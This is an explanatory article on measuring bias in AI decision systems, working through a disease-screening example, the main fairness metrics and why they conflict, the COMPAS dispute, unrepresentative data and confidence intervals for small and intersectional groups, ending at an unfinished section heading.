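# Measuring bias in AI systems and the limits of bias metrics when data are unrepresentative

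## What a bias test of an AI system compares

Measuring bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking whether it treats some groups of people differently from others. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job, return for trial or fall ill, and then act on the predictions. A bias metric expresses the difference between groups as a number, such as how much more often a system misses an illness in one group than in another. That number is calculated from records about particular people, so a system can look fair in its test and still treat people unfairly once it is in use. In *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter on models for public policy, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani warn that such metrics apply only to the sample and the outcomes at hand.

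### The ingredients and the four cells

A bias test needs a prediction, a true outcome and a group label for each person, a threshold that turns predictions into decisions, and a target population. An invented example shows how the test uses them.

A health service looks after 10,000 people. Group A has 8,000 members, of whom 10% have a certain disease without knowing it. Group B has 2,000, of whom 20% have it. Epidemiologists call these shares the prevalence. A model produces a risk score from each person's records and flags everyone whose score passes a threshold. The service offers those people a follow-up scan, which is useful, so being flagged is a benefit. The model flags 720 of the 800 ill people in A and 300 of the 400 in B. It also wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people in each group.

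Crossing the decision with the outcome sorts everyone into four cells, which together form the confusion matrix.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill, flagged (true positives) | 720 | 300 | 1,020 |
| Ill, not flagged (false negatives) | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives) | 720 | 160 | 880 |
| Healthy, not flagged (true negatives) | 6,480 | 1,440 | 7,920 |
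| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 65% | 54% |
| Selection rate | 18% | 23% | 19% |

The rates in the lower half differ mainly in what they divide by. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate or recall, divides the true positives by everyone who is ill, which in group B is 300 out of 400. The false positive rate divides the false positives by everyone who is healthy. Positive predictive value, or precision, divides the true positives by everyone flagged, which in group B is 300 out of 460. The selection rate divides the number of people flagged by the size of the whole group, and it is the only one of the four that can be calculated without knowing who is ill.

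Rates matter because raw counts mislead when groups differ in size. The model wrongly flags 720 people in A and 160 in B, but a healthy person has the same 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group. The difference in a rate between two groups is called a gap. Here the gap in sensitivity is 15 percentage points, because an ill person has a 10% chance of missing the scan in A and a 25% chance in B.

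Which gap matters most depends on what a flag does to people. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest looking at false negatives when the decision helps people, because the people harmed are those who needed help and didn't get it, and at false positives when the decision punishes people. The scan helps people, so the 15-point gap in false negatives matters. If the same flags sent people to jail, the false positive rates, which are equal here, would be the first thing to check. Researchers have defined many formal metrics based on these rates, and the metrics can point in opposite directions. For example, group B has the lower sensitivity but the higher selection rate.

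The other ingredients involve choices too. If the service lowered its threshold, the model would flag more of the people who are ill, but it would also send more healthy people for scans. Most of the figures in the table would change, so the table describes the model at only one threshold. Such figures are most useful when an outside constraint, such as a budget that covers a set number of scans, fixes the threshold.

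The outcome in the example is the disease itself, but real bias tests seldom have such a direct measure. Studies of pretrial release, for instance, usually use rearrest as a proxy for crime. For the group label, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the legally protected characteristic from the variable that represents it in the data. That variable may be missing or inferred from other information.

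The target population is the people to whom the system will apply, which in the example is the 10,000 patients. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give the examples of people under arrest, for a model that informs pretrial release, and loan applicants, for a model that predicts repayment. They caution that a model can perform well on its target population even if people entered that population through unfair decisions by police about whom to arrest or by lenders about whom to approach. They also note that the usual performance measures count every error of one kind as equally bad, so refusing a student loan counts the same as refusing a loan for a holiday home.

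### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it tends to miss the true value in one direction. Suppose the health service's test tended to put the model's sensitivity in group B at 85% when it was really 75%. The estimate would have a statistical bias of 10 percentage points, and the gap between the groups would look like 5 points instead of 15.

In a second sense, bias is a difference between groups. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This definition does not imply fault, since a classifier has to treat cases differently or it would give them all the same label. The 15-point gap is a bias in this sense whatever its cause, and bias metrics measure this kind of bias.

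In everyday speech, "bias" usually means an unjust difference, and some researchers use it that way too. Grazioso and colleagues reserve the word for a systematic and unfair tendency to disadvantage some people in favour of others. Two current documents on the subject therefore differ on whether "bias" implies a moral judgement, so it is worth checking which meaning is intended before quoting either.

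The senses come apart easily. ISO/IEC keeps fairness separate from bias, declines to define it, and gives an example in each direction. A university that hires people with relevant qualifications far more often than people without them is biased, and most would call it fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate treats everyone alike, and qualified applicants would rightly object. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, draw a similar line between errors of representation and inequalities of treatment, and argue that some unequal treatment is appropriate because group membership is sometimes relevant to the decision. (Their third class, process bias, covers departures from ideal reasoning, such as the rules of probability.)

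Accurate data do not settle the moral question either. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Search results with 5% women would have matched that figure, but people could still reasonably have wanted the search engine to show something else.

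Grazioso and colleagues explain that, under European Union rules, a disparity does not by itself amount to discrimination, but it can support a presumption of discrimination. The organisation must then show that it did not breach equal treatment. For the scans, the gap is a reason to ask why the model misses more of the ill people in B and whether the service could do better, which the counts cannot show.

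### What can be wrong with the data

Complaints about "biased data" conflate several faults, and fixing one may not fix another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rarely rates women as suitable for a job. He also collects more records of women, but this doesn't help because his "true outcomes" are ratings by human assessors, and each new record comes with another such rating.

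Sometimes the data contain too few people from a group in absolute terms, even when the sample is perfectly proportionate. A random draw of 200 patients from the health service would include about 40 people from B, of whom about eight would be ill. One extra miss among those eight lowers the sensitivity by 12.5 points. Small numbers affect the model as well as the test. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group making up 5% of the population is likely to get a less robust model even when the sample mirrors that population.

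A group's share can also be too low, however large the dataset. Suppose B made up 5% of a million records instead of its true 20%. Those 50,000 people would be plenty for measuring sensitivity within B, but sensitivity for both groups together would come out at about 89% instead of 85%, because group A, where the model works better, would count for too much. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, has lopsided shares, with about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures from Pakistan or India, in categories such as "bridegroom", than on pictures from North America and Western Europe.

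Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, observe that researchers use "representation bias" for both of these faults, although the remedies can conflict. For example, some datasets deliberately include equal numbers from every group, which helps with small groups but means that the groups' shares of the data don't match their shares of the population.

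Some kinds of people may be missing from the data entirely, which is a harder fault to notice. Group B might have the right number of records and the right share, but only from people who live near a hospital. Smartphone apps collect less data on older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Restaurant inspections that follow complaints provide little information about restaurants that nobody complains about. In the extreme case, if judges never released defendants of a certain kind, no record exists of what such defendants do after release. Statisticians use the term selection bias when entry into the data depends on something related to the quantity being tested.

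Finally, a dataset may include people but lack accurate outcomes or group labels for them. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues describe how repayment records that cover only formal banks understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally. Group labels can also be missing or wrong. Rodolfa and colleagues mention that analysts guess gender or age from name dictionaries, which may come from a different population.

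*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) follows the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller in treating "representative sample" as a vague term that must always be specified, and recommends stating the population, the purpose and the sampling method. No sample can match its population in every respect. For a bias test, a workable definition is that the data match the target population in whatever affects the quantity being tested. For example, distance from the hospital matters only if it changes how well the model works.

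### Why a random split keeps the faults

Developers commonly divide one dataset at random into a training set, often 70% of the records, from which the model learns, and a test set, often the other 30%, on which they measure its performance. Testing the model on records it has not seen reveals overfitting, which can happen when a model learns accidental patterns in its training data.

A random split gives the training and test data about the same make-up. If group B supplies 5% of the records, it supplies about 5% of each part. If doctors overlooked the disease more often in B, their wrong diagnoses appear in both parts, and the test counts the model as correct when it repeats them. Chasalow and Levy note that each part is representative of the original dataset, which may or may not resemble the people the system will be used on.

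In the worked example, suppose that half of the 400 ill people in B live far from the hospital. The model finds 180 of the 200 who live nearby but only 120 of the 200 who live far away, which gives the 75% in the table. If the distant patients never entered the dataset, no split could put them in the test set. The test would then show a sensitivity of about 90% in B, the same as in A, even though the 15-point gap would still exist in the clinic.

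*Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* (2023) compares random splits of three standard datasets with splits that make the test population differ from the training population. For example, it splits the Adult dataset, which holds US census records, by age, education and race. Models that were fair on the training population were usually fair on the test population after a random split, but could become unfair or useless after the other splits.

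Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, start from the same concern and show how much the measured gap depends on who is in the test data. They used the Adult records to predict high income and compared the sensitivity for women and for men on different parts of the test data. The gap was 3 points among women and men matched for similarity, who made up 19% of the test set. Two other ways of choosing test records gave gaps of 23 and 26 points. Peng and colleagues favour the matched records because the causes of past bias may not recur. That is a substantial assumption, and a gap among similar people measures something different from a gap across everyone the system will judge.

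Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, say that researchers often mistake randomly splitting a dataset to test a model for a methodological strength, and that the two halves are wrongly called "independent", since both come from the same source. They prefer bootstrapping, which redraws many samples from the full dataset to estimate how much overfitting has inflated the model's measured performance. This wastes less data, but it still estimates performance in the population that the dataset represents, because resampling cannot add patients who are missing from the dataset.

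Collins and colleagues recommend evaluating a model on data that represent the target population, with separate results by characteristics such as sex and ethnicity where there are enough people in each group. Data are not better just because they are new, and a dataset chosen only because it is available can mislead as badly as the original. *Targeted validation*, a paper on clinical models, adds that the data used to develop a model are sometimes the closest match to the patients it will serve, in which case they may also be the right data for validation.

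## The main bias metrics and why they conflict

Each of the main bias metrics expresses a moral idea about equal treatment as an equation between two groups. The metrics can conflict even when the data are perfect, so this section assumes that the table of 10,000 patients is exactly right. In the formulas, D = 1 means the model flags a person, Y = 1 means the person is ill, and G is the person's group. For example, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B) is the probability that the model flags an ill person in group B.

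### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity reflects the moral idea that a benefit or burden should fall on groups in proportion to their size. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where an organisation may want, or be legally required, to accept equal proportions of each group, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Demographic parity is also easy to check, because measuring selection rates doesn't require knowing the true outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) links this ease of checking to the metric's adoption in many legal and professional frameworks.

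The same comparison can take the form of a ratio:

selection-rate ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most favoured group

The four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), it has become a general convention in fairness research. In the worked example, the ratio is 18% / 23%, or 0.78, so the scans narrowly fail the rule, and group A loses out. But the result depends on what counts as selection. If being left alone were the benefit, the rates would be 82% and 77%, the ratio would be 0.94, and the same decisions would pass.

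Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised. First, a health service could satisfy it by flagging the sickest people in A and random people in B, and something like this can happen by accident when a developer has little data on B. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever prevalence differs between groups. A model that flagged every ill person and nobody else would select 10% of A and 20% of B, giving a ratio of 0.5, much worse than the ratio for the actual, flawed model.

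Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, ran into this problem in an experiment on records of about 130,000 US citizens. They treated the records as the truth. In these records, 12% of Black citizens and 54% of white citizens were likely to sign up for a public service. All six metrics they tried showed substantial bias in a model trained on data to which they had added no bias. They call the selection-rate ratio "particularly ill-suited" to groups whose true rates differ.

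### Equal error rates

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal sensitivity:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In their loan example, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, regardless of group. In the scan example, an ill person in group B should be as likely to get a scan as an ill person in group A.

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people without the condition, so the false positive rates must match too:

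P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds is based on the idea that two people with the same true outcome should face the same risk of a mistake. A perfect model always satisfies it, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues prefer it to demographic parity. Another is the incentive it creates. A model that works well only for the majority fails the test, so the burden of poor predictions shifts from the badly served group to the organisation making the decisions, which then has a reason to collect better data.

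### Equal meaning of a flag or a score

Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Under this equation, the same proportion of flagged people must be ill in both groups, so that a flag is equally strong evidence of illness in each. Equal opportunity instead compares the proportion of ill people whom the model flagged.

Calibration within groups applies to the risk score S itself, before anyone sets a threshold. For every score s, it requires

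P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Among people with a score of 20%, then, 20% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B should be ill. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score meant a higher risk in one group than in the other, a decision-maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

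A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the predictive value averages over everyone above the threshold and one group may have more people far above it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. At a threshold of 50%, their predictive values are 73.1% and 68.5%.

### Fairness to individuals

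The metrics so far compare group averages. Individual fairness, another proposal by Dwork and colleagues, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. To measure it, someone has to decide how similar any two people are for the task, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure can be difficult to find. For instance, if two patients have identical test results but live at different distances from the hospital, whether the model passes may depend on whether they count as similar.

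Counterfactual fairness requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to another group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) places it in a family of definitions that limit the effect of characteristics such as race on decisions. No dataset records what would have happened to the same person in another group, so an analyst has to assume a causal model of how race affects, for example, schooling and test scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that it is unclear what "changing" someone's race would mean. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

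### Which group is worse off?

In the worked example, the answer depends on the metric.

| Metric | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 18% | 23% | A |
| Four-fifths rule | Selection-rate ratio | 0.78 | 1 | A |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 90% | 75% | B |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | 90% and 10% | 75% and 10% | B |
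| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 50% | 65% | Unclear |

Someone who looked only at selection rates might lower the threshold for A, although ill people in A are already more likely to be scanned than ill people in B. The predictive values can be read as showing a disadvantage for either group. Half of the scans in A go to healthy people, compared with about a third in B, but B's higher predictive value could mean that people there have to look sicker before the model flags them. The table omits calibration because the example contains only decisions, not the scores behind them.

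The 2018 paper *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* treats statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive value parity as special cases of equality of opportunity, an idea from political philosophy. On this view, the metrics reflect different moral assumptions, so they can conflict even when each is calculated correctly.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

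Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Chouldechova showed this with an identity that follows from the four cells of the confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with prevalence p:

- The true positives number sensitivity × p × N.
- The false positives number false positive rate × (1 − p) × N.
- The false positives divided by the true positives equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value.

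Putting the first two expressions into the third and rearranging gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

In group A the right-hand side is 0.111 × 1 × 0.9, and in group B it is 0.25 × 0.533 × 0.75. Both come to 0.1, the 10% in the table.

Suppose two groups have the same predictive value and sensitivity. The last two factors are then equal, so the false positive rates can match only if p / (1 − p) matches too, which requires equal prevalence. The exception is a model, such as a perfect one, that never flags a healthy person. Its predictive value is 100% and its false positive rate is zero at any prevalence, so all three rates can be equal across the groups.

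Chouldechova lists three ways to satisfy the identity, each of which gives up one equality. If group A stays as it is, applying them to the scans would require the following rates in group B.

| Equality given up | Sensitivity in B | False positive rate in B | Positive predictive value in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 90% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 10% | 69% |

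If the service gave up equal sensitivity, it would find only 160 of the 400 ill people in B, down from 300 with the present model. If it gave up equal false positive rates, it would send 360 healthy people in B for scans, up from 160. The last row looks best for patients, but it needs a more accurate model for B, and the identity shows only which combinations are arithmetically possible.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores that involves no threshold. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or prevalence is the same in both groups.

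The worked example shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the prevalence, which is 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B. Let x be the average score of ill people and y the average score of healthy people, the same in both groups. Then

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every ill person scores 100% and every healthy person scores 0%. If prevalence were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help a doctor identify who is ill.

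Kleinberg and colleagues show that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal across groups. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with a panel of doctors would not avoid the conflict.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. If both groups had sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the model would select 0.1s + 0.9f of A and 0.2s + 0.8f of B. These are equal only when s = f, meaning the model flags ill and healthy people at the same rate. Bargh therefore recommends checking whether prevalence differs before relying on demographic parity. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove more generally that when prevalence differs, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration.

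Smola and Smola also prove that passing a finite list of metrics never certifies a model as fair, because whenever the two groups' data differ, some further metric will detect a difference. This matters less in practice than it may seem, because the further metric might compare something that nobody has a reason to care about. Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria for the people a model affects.

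### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers studying educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s, as Smola and Smola recount. The conflicts drew much wider attention in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk.

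The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

| COMPAS in Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
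|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (100% minus sensitivity) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to get a low score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova checked ProPublica's data and found that COMPAS approximately satisfied both criteria.

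The two sides were therefore largely right about their own numbers, which the identity connects. With ProPublica's counts, the identity gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. The first factor, which depends only on the rearrest rate, is 1.6 times as large for Black defendants. Even if predictive values and sensitivity had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9.

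This explains much of the gap, but the gap is still harmful. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people with high scores the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were a year longer than the minimum, ProPublica's 21-point gap would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of two and a half months more than white defendants who did not reoffend.

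The gap was also fairly robust. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at 7 too. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

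If the predictive value for Black defendants had to equal the 59% for white defendants, closing the gap in false positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive values differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group.

Two details complicate the story. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had put its dataset together. The error raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%, and it also distorted the predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The figures behind ProPublica's main charge therefore survive better than the predictive values behind the reply. (All of them rest on arrests, which miss many crimes.)

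ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating, so a high rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version of the tool for women, but Broward County did not use it. A score that passes a bias test between one pair of groups can evidently fail the same test between another.

### Choosing by the cost of errors

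One response to the conflict is to equalise the mistake that does the most harm, in line with the advice of Rodolfa and colleagues to look at false negatives when a decision helps people and at false positives when it punishes them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the same view of screening tests and detention, but recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold. Smola and Smola also tie the choice to the setting: error rates might come first in the courts, for example, and selection rates when employers choose staff. (In medicine, Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, reject any single parity rule because missed cases and false alarms have such different consequences.)

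This advice is easy to apply to the scans, but harder when different errors harm different people. Chouldechova cites estimates that in some criminal justice settings a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Those estimates are a reason to track false negatives, whereas concern for innocent defendants is a reason to track false positives. Someone has to decide whose harms count, and by how much, before a comparison of costs can settle the choice. The choice also depends on how the score is used. Some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets help, so a high score there is a benefit.

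*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that reporting any one metric alone hides what the organisation gave up to improve it.

### Rejecting parity as the goal

Corbett-Davies and colleagues reject the idea that any of these equations should be the goal. They start from the costs and benefits of each decision. Screening someone for diabetes is worthwhile if the person's risk multiplied by the benefit of early treatment exceeds the cost of the test, which gives a threshold of

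cost of test / benefit of treatment

If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, everyone with a risk above 2% should have the test, whatever their group. Error rates may then differ between groups, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues would not try to equalise them.

In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain why differences should be expected. A group's error rates depend on the threshold and on how risk is spread within the group, including among people far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. For example, suppose a second model, which is calibrated, gives each of the same 10,000 patients a risk of either 5% or 55%, and the service scans everyone at 55%.

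| Second model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 55% risk, all flagged | 800 (440 ill) | 600 (330 ill) |
| People at 5% risk, none flagged | 7,200 (360 ill) | 1,400 (70 ill) |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 82.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 55% |

People with the same risk get the same treatment, yet sensitivity differs by 27.5 points between A and B. To close the gap by raising sensitivity in A, the service would have to scan about 4,400 people there whose risk is only 5%, while refusing scans to people in B with the same risk. To close it by lowering sensitivity in B, the service would have to withhold scans from 200 people there at 55% risk, of whom 110 are ill. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such adjustments, which force error rates to match, can harm members of every group.

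Consistent with this, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible model that knows each person's group gives scores that mean the same in every group, but does not generally have equal error rates. In one situation they describe, the groups differ only in prevalence and the disease looks the same in both. A model that ignores group membership will then have the same error rates in each group, but a given score will mean different things in each.

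The case against parity depends heavily on good risk scores, and calibration does not guarantee them. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could discriminate with a calibrated score by basing it on neighbourhood alone and ignoring income and credit history. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank would still turn away reliable minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. A developer could do the same damage by carelessly leaving out useful information. Such a model would often fail equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues wanted the metric to put this kind of pressure on developers.

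A single threshold is also less clearly right when places are limited. Everyone whose diabetes risk is above 2% can be tested, but a college that admits one applicant has to refuse another, and people disagree about how much weight to give diversity against grades. Corbett-Davies and colleagues still argue against parity rules in admissions, showing that several popular definitions of fairness would typically produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could admit by pursuing those aims directly.

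A gap in error rates is therefore ambiguous, but its direction can be informative. Chouldechova notes that when predictive values are equal, the group with higher prevalence will generally have more false positives and fewer false negatives. This was true of Black defendants in the COMPAS data and is true of group B under the second model. In the original worked example, B has twice the prevalence of A but lower sensitivity, which higher prevalence does not readily explain. A more likely cause is that the model has poorer information about some people in B, such as those who live far from the hospital.

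## Small groups and statistical uncertainty

The figures so far describe all 10,000 patients, with the true outcome known for each. A real bias test usually relies on a sample because finding out who is ill costs money, so its result depends partly on chance.

Suppose the health service picks 1,000 patients at random and checks all of them for the disease. If the sample mirrors the population exactly, it contains 800 people from A, of whom 80 are ill, and 200 from B, of whom 40 are ill. The model finds 72 of the 80 and 30 of the 40, so the measured sensitivities are 90% and 75%. Both happen to be correct, but the service cannot know that, and another sample of 1,000 would give different figures.

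### Intervals for a rate and for a gap

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version for a sensitivity p, measured on n ill people, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Confidence intervals based on a group's own variance work badly in small groups. If a model finds three ill people out of three, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, although three patients are too few to justify that certainty. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested such intervals on hospital data and found that they contained the true value much less often than they should.

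The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true sensitivity at which the observed result would be unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 81% to 95% for A and from about 60% to 86% for B, so the model might miss anywhere from one in seven to two in five ill people in B.

Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals into an interval for the gap. Write d for the measured gap, and L and U for the lower and upper Wilson limits of each group:

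lower limit = d − √((p_A − L_A)² + (U_B − p_B)²)

upper limit = d + √((U_A − p_A)² + (p_B − L_B)²)

The gap would be smaller than it looks if the true sensitivity were lower than measured in A and higher than measured in B. Both errors are unlikely to be large in the same sample, so the method squares and adds them instead of simply adding them. The 15-point gap could then lie anywhere from about 1 to 31 points. (The intervals for A and B overlap, yet the interval for the gap excludes zero, so overlap alone is not evidence that two groups are alike.)

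A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if its 95% interval excludes zero. This gap is only just significant. If the model had found 31 ill people in B instead of 30, the interval would have run from about −1 to 28 points. If the service repeated the test on fresh samples of the same size, the gap would not be significant in roughly four tests out of ten.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. If patients who live far from the hospital never enter the data, a larger sample narrows the interval but does not correct the error caused by leaving them out.

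### Why true cases matter more than people

The test includes 200 people from B, but the sensitivity estimate for B depends only on the 40 who have the disease. The false positive rate depends on the other 160, and its interval is much narrower, from about 6% to 16%. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, therefore treats the number of true cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size. If the disease affected 2% of B instead of 20%, a sample of 200 would include about four cases.

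Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. The service could instead choose 500 people from each group, which would give it 50 ill people from A and 100 from B. With the same sensitivities, the interval for the gap would still run from about 1 to 26 points. The service would also have to reweight any combined figure, because B would make up half of the test.

The number of cases can overstate how much independent evidence a dataset contains if several records come from one person. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed tests of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, they found evidence that particular combinations of race and gender had an effect beyond the separate effects of race and gender. The separate effects remained when they averaged the clips by speaker, but the evidence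 for an additional effect disappeared.

Published tests vary widely in size. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies. One, on knee osteoarthritis, had a test set of 55 patients, while another, on heart disease and fracture risk, had at least 5,000 people in every subgroup.

### Combinations of characteristics

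A model can work tolerably well for women overall and for an ethnic minority overall but badly for women in that minority. Researchers use "intersectional" for groups defined by several characteristics. Checking them splits the data into more groups, with fewer examples in each.

Suppose the service splits its sample by two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups, which makes 40 combinations. Each combination then has an average of three of the 120 ill people. With three ill people, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the model finds two of the three, the Wilson interval runs from about 21% to 94%. If it finds all three, the interval still starts at 44%.

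The number of groups can be far higher than forty. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups in a European example with three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before adding age. Even large datasets can include very few people from some groups. Herlihy and colleagues' test set of 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of their 32 combinations of characteristics had fewer than 25 patients.

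Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates where this "no-power" zone lies for selection rates. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for the difference to be significant. If the system rejects 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Ferrara and colleagues use a standard large-sample test when every count is at least 30 and a Bayesian test otherwise, but the Bayesian test cannot make up for the lack of data in a tiny group.

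Analysts often drop small groups or merge them into "other". Herlihy and colleagues object that this can hide the harm that an intersectional test should reveal, since the people in a merged group may have little in common.

### Why the largest gap is exaggerated
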